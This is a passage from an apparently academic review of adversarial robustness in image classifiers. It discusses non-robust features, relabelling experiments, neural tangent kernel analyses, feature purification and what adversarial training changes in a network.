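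An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers the usefulness of a linear feature a · x by ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. This is a special case of the formula that Goh derives in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). In the example of planes and cars, the feature is the sum of the 10,000 pixel deviations, divided by about 102 to give it a variance of 1. Its usefulness is then 100/102 ≈ 0.98, and the attack subtracts ε × 10,000/102 ≈ 98ε. The feature becomes non-robust once ε exceeds 0.01, about a third of the common radius of 8/255.

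### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They first trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier, on clean images. For every training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still clearly showed a dog might now be labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

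If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the original network, the new one would learn nothing that helps with ordinary images. Its accuracy was in fact far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a reduced photograph collection) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
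| Perturbed images, target class set by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is better evidence than the middle one, even though its figures are lower. With random targets, a perturbation can make a robust feature weakly predictive of the new label. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but every attack shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the new label's value, which creates a weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target data. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, and more complex robust features might leak more.

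When the true class determines the target, every dog image is labeled "frog", so a network that relied on the visible animal would classify dogs in the test set as frogs. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% after training on this version, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the 43.7%.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be distilling the old one, copying its behaviour through the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. They add that if it is copying features, those features must predict the true labels of ordinary images, which is what they set out to show.

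### How useful are the patterns?

The result extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five medical datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers chose the targets at random, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage.

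In the same networks, the patterns also seem to hold only for images like those in the training set. Cleanly trained networks scored 88.55% on PathMNIST and adversarially trained ones scored 76.08%. But on images damaged by blur, noise and similar corruptions, the cleanly trained networks scored 24.89% and the adversarially trained ones 45.78%. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features mislead cleanly trained networks even on some unmodified test images, where adversarially trained networks do better.

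Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built a robust dataset that keeps only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and a non-robust dataset that keeps only those a cleanly trained network uses. They trained several kinds of model on each. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a supervised network trained on the non-robust dataset kept 64.5% of the accuracy it had after training on natural images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels to restore noisy images, kept only 14.1%. On the robust dataset, the two kept 88.0% and 86.1%. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

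That conclusion narrows the data view without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful pattern as one that helps predict the label, so a model trained without labels may gain little from learning a faint pattern that does only that. But the result counts against the stronger idea that anything that learns well from images will depend on the same fragile patterns.

### Does removing the patterns make a network robust?

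Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. In principle, only features that the robust network uses still predict the labels.

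Clean training on this dataset produced a network with substantial robust accuracy on the original test images. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the dataset from a cleanly trained network, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. They infer that adversarial vulnerability is not inherent to clean training, since the same training can produce a much more robust network on different data.

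Later tests weaken this inference considerably. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 61.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 for adversarial training, but only 2.0% for clean training on the robust dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found limited robustness under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

This failure has two possible explanations. One is that the removal was incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features. The other is that clean training may produce fragile networks even from robust features, as the purification and averaging accounts predict. Separating these explanations would require a dataset that can be verified to contain no non-robust features, and nobody has such a dataset of photographs.

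### Attacks from which another network learns nothing

Some adversarial examples carry no useful pattern at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while protecting ten others trained from different random starts. Instead of minimizing only the attacked network's loss for the target class, he minimized

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, true class),

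where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten, and x′ is the perturbed image. A pattern that really indicates the target class would mislead the ten networks too, so the second term discourages it.

At a radius of 8/255, these attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the original network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each class's target set to the next class in the list. Training on images from ordinary attacks gave 23.7% accuracy on clean test images, while training on images from his attacks gave 2.5%. The network trained on his images had learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels, and it gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

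Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. A shift of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data left it robust, so the vulnerability here comes from overfitting to label noise.

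Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They meant to claim only that many adversarial examples use non-robust features, not that all do, so fixing the "bugs" in a network would not be enough. They also point out that Nakkiran's attacks strengthen the link between transfer and data features, because networks learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had already found that transferred attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from relabelled images.

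The definition of a non-robust feature is less sound. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs that never occur. Goh found that adding a fragile, useless feature to a robust, useful one also gives a "useful, non-robust" feature. Engstrom and colleagues concede the gap but note that the bottom row of their results excludes Goh's case in practice, because an attack on such a combination would flip only the useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label.

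### An attack that needs no trained network

If the patterns lie in the data, a model that learns no representation should be able to exploit them too. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this with the neural tangent kernel, which stays fixed in the lazy regime. When an infinitely wide network trains on squared error, its average prediction after time t has a closed form:

fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y.

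Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, and e^(…) is a matrix exponential. The bracketed term is zero at the start of training and approaches I as training continues, so the formula approaches the usual kernel-machine prediction.

To attack an input x with label y, one moves each pixel by ε in the direction

−y · sign(∇ₓ fₜ(x)).

Only Θ(x, X) depends on x, so an attacker can compute the gradient from the architecture, the training images and their labels, without knowing the network's weights or training a substitute.

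Tsilivis and Kempe tried these perturbations on wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes. Throughout training, the kernel's gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the networks' own. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks' weights, and eventually drove robust accuracy to 0%.

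This helps answer an objection to the theorems on lazy networks, that the fragility might come solely from the random starting weights. The kernel's perturbation contains no information about any particular network's random weights, so those weights can't explain why it works. The match may be partly due to the set-up, since Tsilivis and Kempe often subtracted each network's random starting output before comparing the network with the kernel.

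### Which kernel features are robust

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each kernel feature as a separate classifier. A kernel feature is the part of the prediction that comes from one eigenvector of Θ(X, X). They measured each feature's usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness by its accuracy after a one-step attack on that feature alone.

Among the first 100 features for cars and planes, many predicted the label better than chance but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. These features look like noise to people. The robust features clustered at the largest eigenvalues for every architecture tested and on both datasets. The leading features also looked very similar across seven kernels, which would help explain why attacks transfer between architectures.

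Goh's linear features suggest why large eigenvalues are associated with robustness. He used the singular vectors of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. A perturbation of length 0.5 is a tenth of the normal variation along a direction where images vary by 5, but five times the normal variation along one where they vary by 0.1. No single direction in Goh's plot was both clearly useful and fragile, but adding up many weak, fragile directions produced a feature that was both, much as the pixel sum does.

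Eigenvalues also determine the order of learning. By time t, a kernel feature with eigenvalue λ has reached a share 1 − e^(−ηλt) of its final size. When ηt = 0.05, that share is 99% for an eigenvalue of 100 and 5% for an eigenvalue of 1. A lazy network therefore fits mostly robust features early and adds fragile ones later, gaining accuracy and losing robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar trade-off late in the training of ordinary networks. Discarding the fragile features afterwards does not solve the problem, since Tsilivis and Kempe could not build an accurate and robust kernel machine from the robust ones.

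### Lazy networks can learn from perturbations too

The relabelling experiment used deep networks that presumably learned features. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* that the experiment can also work in the lazy regime, for two-layer networks so wide that training hardly changes which hidden units are active.

For the simplest loss they consider, the perturbation of a training image xₙ is parallel to

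(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξ,

where T is the training time, N is the number of training examples, and Φ is a positive weight that is larger for more similar images. The remainder ξ includes the effect of the random starting weights. For inputs of length √d, the sum can grow to a length of about T√d, while ξ stays of roughly constant length. One perturbation can thus contain a label-weighted sum of the whole training set.

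We call this sum u and ignore its variation from image to image. An attack towards a random label t, which is +1 or −1, changes the image from x to about x + t·u, and the changed image is given the label t. Lazy training adds up each label times its input, which here is t(x + t·u) = t·x + u, because t² = 1. Over many images the t·x terms mostly cancel, since the labels are random, while the u terms accumulate, so the new network ends up with nearly the same sum as the original.

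The theorem guarantees agreement between the two networks only for test inputs that are far enough from each network's approximate decision boundary and that both approximations classify the same way. Higher input dimension makes the distance requirements easier to satisfy. Because the theorem holds for any data distribution, including one with random labels, it shows that the second network copies the first, but not that the copied pattern predicts anything, which depends on the data.

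In an earlier paper, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the feature-learning regime, assuming nearly perpendicular training examples and infinitely long training. In that setting too, the perturbation is a label-weighted sum of training examples, so success in the relabelling experiment is not evidence that either network learned a representation.

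The formula also shows how attacks could transfer between lazy networks. Wang and colleagues' theorem lets the weights move very little, so the random part of the gradient dominates. Kumano and colleagues allow more movement, so the part that comes from the data can dominate while the network is still lazy, and that part is the same for every random start.

### A rival explanation or a different question?

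A fixed kernel can rely on data features that are useful but not robust, so a network can depend on such features without learning a representation. This does not explain why networks that do learn representations also depend on these features.

For those networks, the data view is largely compatible with feature purification and feature averaging, because the data contain the pattern that the attacker exploits and gradient descent makes the network depend on it. The direction of Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixture, Mw*, is a useful, non-robust feature, since it predicts the label almost perfectly but a tiny perturbation can reverse that prediction. On clustered data, the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, which the averaging network uses, is also such a feature.

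The data alone can't explain why a classifier depends on fragile patterns. Min and Vidal's modified network and a nearest-neighbour classifier both fit clustered data without relying on the fragile sum. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although training with standard losses produces an accurate but fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some architectures may never learn the fragile patterns in their training data.

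The accounts based on random weights and interference conflict more directly with the data view, because they describe attacks that need not carry any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how common such attacks are by running each perturbed image through four other networks trained the same way. It counts an attack as changing data features if their outputs change about as much as they do between clean images of the two classes, and as a bug if their outputs hardly change. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of successful attacks at small radii were bugs, but most attacks at larger radii changed data features.

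A separate check showed a similar split. After random flips, crops and small rotations, 95.1% of ordinary attacks at a radius of 16/255 kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of attacks designed not to transfer.

The method cannot distinguish data features from a weakness that all the networks share for another reason. If the networks arrange their overlapping features in nearly the same way, as in some of Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, attacks that exploit interference between those features also transfer. The method would then misclassify these attacks as changes to data features.

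## Can a model with fixed features be robust?

Lazy networks and kernel machines are vulnerable although they learn no features, so vulnerability does not require learned features. What feature learning could contribute to robustness depends on why these models are vulnerable. If the cause is the random initial weights, a better initialization could make a lazy network robust. If any fixed representation is too rigid, only a network that learns features can be robust. If the problem is only that untrained networks have the wrong features, a model with the right fixed features could be robust.

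### What the random start contributes

A lazy network's prediction is its random starting output plus whatever training adds. Dohmatob and Bietti examined the starting output's effect by comparing several ways of training a two-layer network on the same task. Each input is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and the target is a quadratic function,

f*(x) = xᵀBx + b₀,

where B is a fixed d × d matrix and b₀ makes the average output zero. The hidden units square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. The network has unlimited data, so a small sample or noisy labels cannot cause errors.

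Dohmatob and Bietti measure a model's sensitivity as the average squared length of its gradient with respect to the input, divided by the same quantity for the target function. A score of 1 means the model is as sensitive as the target, and a higher score is worse. A small perturbation of length δ can change the output by about δ times the gradient's length, so for an accurate model the score reflects how much error an attacker can add.

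They compare three models:

- **The fully trained network.** Stochastic gradient descent moves the hidden weights freely. With at least d units, the network converges to the target, so its score is 1 whatever its starting weights were.
- **The tangent model.** This is the linear approximation from the lazy regime without the starting output: 2 Σ (aⱼ · x)(wⱼ · x) − c. The random weights wⱼ stay fixed, and training chooses the aⱼ and c. With at least d units, it too can match any quadratic function, and its score is again 1.
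- **The lazy network.** This is the tangent model plus the starting output, Σ zⱼ(wⱼ · x)², where the zⱼ are random output weights. According to the theorem, it has the same average test error as the tangent model, but its score is higher by the starting function's own score. If the squared entries of B sum to 1, the increase is about 1, which doubles the average squared gradient.

The two statements about the lazy network cannot both be true once it has d or more units. Every function in this setting is quadratic, so a model with no test error has the same matrix as the target, and therefore the same gradient and a score of 1. Training can cancel the starting function completely by setting aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2. If training left it in place, the test error and the squared gradient would rise by the same relative amount.

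Another result in the same paper supports the more modest conclusion that a random start does harm to the extent that training leaves it in place. When Dohmatob and Bietti train only the output weights and use a penalty to imitate early stopping, the random starting output worsens both accuracy and robustness. The harm disappears as the penalty goes to zero.

With a limited training set, a lazy network can keep much of its starting function. If it has more weights than training examples, it can fit every label without changing that function where the data don't constrain it. This is consistent with Min and Vidal's experiment with large starting weights, where the network's remaining weakness lay in directions that the data hardly covered.

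Although the random starting function can add to a lazy network's vulnerability, it is not the only source. The wide networks of Tsilivis and Kempe fell to 0% robust accuracy even with that function subtracted from their output.

Noisy labels may be another cause of vulnerability. In *benign overfitting*, a model fits even the noise in its training labels and still predicts well on new inputs. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends an analysis of this from linear models to two-layer networks in the lazy regime, and argues that the solution gradient descent finds in these networks is vulnerable. Dohmatob and Bietti's setting excludes this cause, since label noise has no influence on a model trained on unlimited data.

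Their comparison also provides little evidence about whether fixed features can be robust in absolute terms, because the target itself is fragile. For any matrix B, a perturbation of length about 0.7 is enough to shift the target's output by one standard deviation. In the experiments with d = 450, the inputs have length √d, or about 21, so this is only 3% of an input's length. No accurate model could be more robust than the target, and a random network is fragile at a similar scale. The results show that a fixed representation need not add sensitivity to a task, but testing whether it can be robust requires a task with a robust solution.

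They do show one disadvantage of keeping the features fixed. When the target depends on a single direction in the input and the network has d/2 units, the fully trained network learns the target exactly, since one unit is enough. The tangent model's error is still a quarter of what it would be if the model always predicted zero, because its random weights are not aligned with that direction.

### Why random features cannot ignore weak signals

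The sparse-coding model in *Feature Purification* has a robust solution, a network with one thresholded unit per feature. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that no predictor based on their network's initial tangent kernel can match its robustness. Their proof uses the simplest version of the data, in which each of the d input coordinates is a feature and there is no noise.

The tangent kernel gives predictors of the form

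p(x) = Σ (vᵢ · x) gᵢ(x).

The gate gᵢ(x) equals 1 if the random sum wᵢ · x is above a threshold, −1 if it is below minus that threshold, and 0 in between. In the theorem, noise can smooth these jumps. The weights wᵢ stay at their random values, and training can change only the vᵢ.

Theorem 5.6 covers attacks that change each coordinate by at most 1/k¹⁰⁰, where k is roughly the number of features present in an input. Whatever the vᵢ are, the robust error is at least one half in the limit of large d, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. An adversarially trained network withstands changes of up to about 1/k^1.76, a far larger radius. Since the theorem allows any vᵢ, adversarial training of the kernel machine cannot help either. (The theorem's main statement sets k = 1/dᶜ, evidently a misprint for k = dᶜ, because k counts features and the appendix lets it grow as a power of d.)

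The weakness comes from the random gates, which can't detect whether one particular coordinate is large because each gate's sum mixes all the coordinates. A model must detect this to ignore small amounts of absent features, as thresholded units do.

In the earlier example, d = 10,000 and each input has 28 features of size 0.19. The input therefore has length about 1 and contributes about 1 to a random gate's sum. If an attacker changes every coordinate by 0.02, each change is only about a tenth the size of a real feature, but the whole perturbation has length 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. If its direction is unrelated to the gate's weights, it contributes about 2 to the sum, twice as much as the input. A unit that depends on a single coordinate and has a threshold of 0.095 would not respond to the same change when its feature is absent.

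Allen-Zhu and Li's proof turns this into a guaranteed error:

1. Adding a little random noise to the input smooths the gates, so the predictor behaves almost like a polynomial of fixed degree.
2. The attacker chooses a perturbation, spread over many coordinates, that makes this polynomial large.
3. Each input contains few features, so about √d inputs can have no features in common. Their combined effect on the polynomial is limited, and most of them hardly change its value.
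4. For most inputs z, the predictor therefore gives z and −z the same label after the perturbation. Their true labels are opposite, so one of the two answers is wrong.

A linear classifier is the simplest illustration of the last step. In the example, changing every coordinate by 0.02 in the most effective direction adds 200 to the output. The inputs z and −z contribute only about +1 and −1, so both get the same label after the change.

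A rough calculation with the same numbers shows how much learned features and thresholds help. Each model fails approximately when the attacker's effect on the output reaches the size of the signal, which is 1:

| Model | Effect of changing each coordinate by τ | Change per coordinate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | dτ | 0.0001 |
| Cleanly trained network, with dense mixtures | k²τ | 0.0013 |
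| Network with one pure unit per feature | kτ | 0.036 |

As with the ℓ2 perturbations considered earlier, the cleanly trained network falls between the other two.

The lower bound for the tangent kernel is much harder to apply to a real network. Its proof covers networks of up to d^C units, for any constant C above 1, and requires the radius raised to the power 100,000(C + 1) to be at least 1/d. At the stated radius of 1/k¹⁰⁰, the input would need more than 2^20,000,000 dimensions even for k = 2. The theorem establishes a separation in principle, and the argument about gates makes it plausible at ordinary sizes, but the proof doesn't provide a figure for inputs the size of a photograph.

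The theorem also does not apply to every fixed representation. Suppose someone knew the data features in advance and built one thresholded unit for each. Training would only need to set the output weights, so the model would be linear in a fixed set of features and have a fixed kernel. It would also be robust, because it could represent the same function as the pure network. The nearest-neighbour classifier on clustered data is another example of a robust model with fixed features.

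Fixing the features therefore doesn't by itself prevent robustness. But the robust features depend on the data, while the initial tangent kernel depends only on the architecture and the random weights. To be robust, a network needs information about the data that this kernel lacks, and learning features is one way to get it.

### Selecting or replacing the kernel's features

The initial kernel may already contain enough robust features, and its vulnerability may come from the fragile ones mixed in with them. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the kernel features by robustness. They then built a series of kernel machines from the top of the ranking, adding more features each time and keeping the original eigenvalues. They attacked each machine directly with one-step and ten-step attacks, and also with perturbations made for the full kernel.

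For cars and planes, filtering brought some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. For all ten MNIST digits, no selection of features gave useful accuracy without giving up robustness, even though MNIST is an easy dataset. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough on their own, and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary for the models they considered.

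The conclusion is reasonable, but a feature can pass the test and still fail on many images. The test scores each feature alone, and Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. Suppose that on one image, an attack can reduce one feature's contribution to the correct answer from 1 to 0.5 and another's from 0.2 to −0.8. The second feature may have passed the test because it resists attacks on other images. Together, the two features give the correct answer on the clean image, with a total of 1.2, and the wrong answer under attack, with a total of −0.3.

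The filter also keeps or drops features without adjusting their weights to resist attacks. A different combination of the same features might do better, so the experiment doesn't establish the best robust accuracy the kernel could reach.

A small experiment by Tsilivis and Kempe comes closer to testing this. They adversarially trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and replaced it with its linear approximation either at the start or after 25 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They then continued adversarial training on the linear model, whose kernel stayed fixed, and computed the attacks against that model.

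Training did not collapse, but progress seemed to stall compared with the ordinary network. Freezing the kernel earlier widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy. The version frozen at the start had only the random network's features, and adversarial training could adjust only how it combined them. The versions frozen later had features that adversarial training had already changed. Their smaller gap suggests that which features a network has matters more than whether they stay fixed.

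However, this experiment can't settle the matter, because the linear approximation includes the network's current prediction as well as its current kernel. A model frozen after 50 epochs therefore starts with a classifier that has already had 50 epochs of adversarial training, and part of its advantage may come from that classifier rather than from the kernel. The choice of epoch may matter too. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) notes that earlier studies looked only at the early stage of adversarial training, whereas the kernel can keep changing as training continues.

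### What happens when the weights may move further

If the initial features are inadequate, letting a network change them should make it more robust. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial training experiment, robust accuracy did rise when the weights could move further.

The permitted distance controls how much the output can change, as well as feature learning. If each of m units can move by C/√m, the output can change by up to C. The distance to the decision boundary is roughly the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient. For images of 784 pixels, scaled to length 1, the random gradient has a length of about 20. If the gradient stays about that long, an output of 1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.05, and an output of 5 puts it at 0.25.

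To produce an output of 5, each weight vector in a network of 1,000 units would have to move by at least 5/√1,000 ≈ 0.16, which is small compared with its starting length of about 28. In a network of a million units, it would have to move by at least 0.005. A very wide network could therefore become several times more robust while its features hardly change, because the trained part of its output outweighs the random part. If robustness improves as the weights move further, the cause could be better features, a larger output or both.

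The calculation also shows what Wang and colleagues exclude from their theorem on lazy networks by holding C constant as the input dimension d grows. If C could grow like √d, the trained part of the output could become large enough to offset the random gradient, and the proof would no longer apply. With enough units, such a network would still have a nearly fixed kernel, and its robustness would then depend on the kernel's features. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound addresses this limitation, and it holds for trained weights of any size.

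The size of C also matters in a dispute about adversarial training. In 2019 Gao and colleagues presented a proof that adversarial training finds robust classifiers in very wide networks. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the proof bounds the gap between the trained network's robust training error and that of the best network available in the lazy setting. A small gap makes the trained network robust only if the best network is robust too. If that network fails on 90% of perturbed examples, adversarial training can converge as the proof predicts and still produce a fragile classifier.

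Gao and colleagues assume that a model with fixed features can be robust, which Wang and colleagues' theorem may contradict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differ, such as in using smooth activation functions or ReLUs, but think these differences may not matter. They add that the earlier guarantee covers only training examples, while their own result concerns robustness on new inputs.

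The last objection is weaker than the first, because Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to any input chosen independently of the random weights, including a training example. The more important issue is how far each side lets the weights move. For a particular dataset, one could choose C as large as the task requires and then make the network wide enough to remain lazy. A robust network might then exist without contradicting a theorem that keeps C constant as d grows. The assumption is then a claim about the kernel and the data, which a proof of convergence cannot establish.

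### An experiment that would separate the causes

These experiments change several things at once. Letting the weights move further changes the features but also increases the output, and freezing a kernel later also preserves a better-trained classifier. A cleaner experiment would vary how much the features move while keeping the starting output and clean accuracy the same.

The output scaling of Geiger and colleagues provides a way to vary how much a network's features change while keeping its architecture the same. One would train α[f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)] for a range of values of α, where subtracting f(x; w₀) removes the random starting function. A small α lets the features change, and a large α keeps them nearly fixed, which is called the lazy regime. Squared loss would be a better choice than logistic loss, because long training on the logistic loss eventually takes a network out of the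 lazy regime.

The models must have matching clean accuracy, because linearized networks can be far less accurate than feature-learning ones, as in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues. One could use a task on which lazy networks do as well as feature-learning ones, or give the more accurate networks fewer training examples until the accuracies match. The main measurement would be the smallest perturbation a strong attack needs to cause an error on images that all the models classify correctly. If attacks still needed smaller perturbations on lazy models than on feature-learning ones, neither the starting function nor a difference in clean accuracy could explain the gap.

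A further comparison would test the features themselves by fitting a new kernel machine to clean images with each of three kernels, taken from the same network at initialization, after clean training and after adversarial training. The network's own predictions would be discarded. All three machines would have fixed features, and none would see an adversarial example during the final fit. All three should therefore be fragile if fixing the features causes fragility. If the cause is instead having the wrong features, the kernel from adversarial training should produce a much more robust classifier than the other two.

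## What does adversarial training change in a network?

If learned features make a network vulnerable, training that makes it robust should change those features. Adversarial training might remove a small impurity from every feature, replace fragile features with robust ones, or discard some features. It might also leave the hidden layers as they are and change only how the last layer combines their features. Researchers have found support for all four possibilities, but they used different networks, data and measurements.

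### A small repair in every layer

According to the purification theory, adversarial training removes the dense mixtures and leaves the main features almost unchanged. *Feature Purification* states a strict version of this principle, in which adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes the non-robust ones that clean training learned.

The theory covers only one hidden layer, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested the layers of a deep network, ResNet-34, one at a time on CIFAR-10:

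1. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs.
2. They chose one convolutional layer, froze every layer below it, and reset that layer and all later ones to random weights.
3. They trained the reset layers on clean images for 50 epochs.
4. They trained the same layers adversarially until the network was as accurate and robust as after step 1.

After step 3, the network classified more than 80% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%, even though every frozen layer came from a robust network. After step 4, robust accuracy was above 42% and clean accuracy above 65%. The chosen layer ranged from the 9th to the 29th of 31. When it was the 29th, training only three convolutional layers and the readout on clean images reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

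A network can therefore be vulnerable without fragile early layers, because clean training can create the vulnerability near the output. The purification hypothesis predicts this. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that even when clean training starts from perfectly pure features, each gradient step adds dense mixtures, which build up. But the data view can also explain the result, because frozen layers from a robust network may still let through some fragile, predictive patterns that the newly trained layers could learn to use.

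*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* argued that once hidden units are pure, clean training on a new task produces a robust classifier. The ResNet-34 result limits this prediction, because the robustness was lost when further hidden layers on top were trained cleanly.

Allen-Zhu and Li stopped step 4 as soon as robustness had recovered. They explain that with weight decay, longer training could change individual units a lot, and two units could even swap roles. The high cosines between cleanly and adversarially trained weights therefore show that a small change is enough to make the network robust, but adversarial training may sometimes change the weights more.

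Adversarial training usually starts from random weights rather than from a cleanly trained network. The starting point made little difference to ResNet-34's final robustness. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.0% from cleanly trained weights and 45.7% from random ones, and the gap was at most half a percentage point under three other attacks. However, two equally robust networks can still have different features.

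Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the part that adversarial training removes is dense. They rebuilt adversarial perturbations as weighted sums of a robust network's features, with a penalty for using many of them. Perturbations made for the cleanly trained network needed more features than those made for the robust network, as the theory predicts. But the test is biased toward this result. A perturbation that follows a network's gradient is a weighted sum of that network's own first-layer filters, so the robust network's perturbations should be easier to rebuild from its features.

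### A kernel that turns further and settles sooner

Tsilivis and Kempe measured change through the neural tangent kernel instead of the weights. Outside the lazy regime, the kernel changes during training, so they recomputed it from the network's current gradients. They trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 cleanly and adversarially, and compared kernel matrices from different times with the distance

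d(Θ₁, Θ₂) = 1 − ⟨Θ₁, Θ₂⟩ / (‖Θ₁‖ ‖Θ₂‖),

where ⟨Θ₁, Θ₂⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This is one minus a cosine, so it ignores the kernel's overall size and measures only how far it has rotated.

The kernels under clean and adversarial training both rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. The kernel under adversarial training rotated further, but it stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. The kernel under clean training kept growing, and its final norm was orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe also measured the share of the kernel in its 20 largest eigenvalues, as the sum of their squares divided by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. This share was larger under adversarial training, and the corresponding eigenvectors also rotated substantially. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the network learns new robust features early and comes to depend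 more on them.

The rotation is good evidence that adversarial training changes the representation, but the other measurements are harder to interpret. Multiplying a network's output by 10 multiplies its kernel by 100 without changing any predicted class. Clean training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the outputs, so the larger norm may be unrelated to fragile features.

The eigenvalues are also an imperfect guide to what the network depends on. In a kernel machine trained to the end on squared error, the i-th kernel feature contributes vᵢvᵢᵀY to the predictions on the training examples, whatever its eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue only makes training fit the feature sooner, so it gives the feature more influence on those predictions only if training stops before fitting the others. This is plausible under adversarial training, because networks rarely fit all the perturbed examples.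 Tsilivis and Kempe had shown that the top features are robust for fixed kernels, but they only assume that this still holds after the kernel has changed.

During adversarial training, Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel on the current perturbed images, which change along with the network. Some of the kernel's measured rotation may therefore come from changes in the images rather than in the weights.

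This does not directly contradict purification, because Tsilivis and Kempe measured change from random initialization. Allen-Zhu and Li also expect large changes from random initialization, under both clean and adversarial training. They expect a small change only between a cleanly trained network and the robust network made from it.

In fact, the kernel might not register purification at all. In Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network, the gradient with respect to a unit's weights is x if the unit is active and zero otherwise, so

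Θ(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (number of units active at both x and x′).

In the worked example with 10,000 features, removing the dense mixture changes a unit's weighted sum on a clean input by about 0.003, while the unit's threshold is about 0.095. Almost no units switch on or off, so the kernel on clean inputs stays nearly the same even as the network becomes more robust. If a cleanly trained network's kernel were very different by the end of further adversarial training, that would therefore be evidence of something beyond purification.

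### Replacing textures with ears

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) finds that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. This is a larger change than the one described in *Feature Purification*, which Yuanzhi Li also co-wrote, and that paper's principle rules it out.

The artificial images consist of patches. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of the two plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature is about as weak as the noise but appears in many patches, like the texture of fur. The perturbation radius is of the same order as the strength of the non-robust feature, so an attacker can replace one class's texture with another's but can barely alter the ears.

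The model is a two-layer convolutional network whose activation function is cubic for small positive inputs. This cubic shape determines which feature the network learns first. If a unit's weights have a small overlap s with a feature of strength β, the unit's response is proportional to (βs)³. Training then increases s at a rate proportional to β³s², summed over all the patches that contain the feature.

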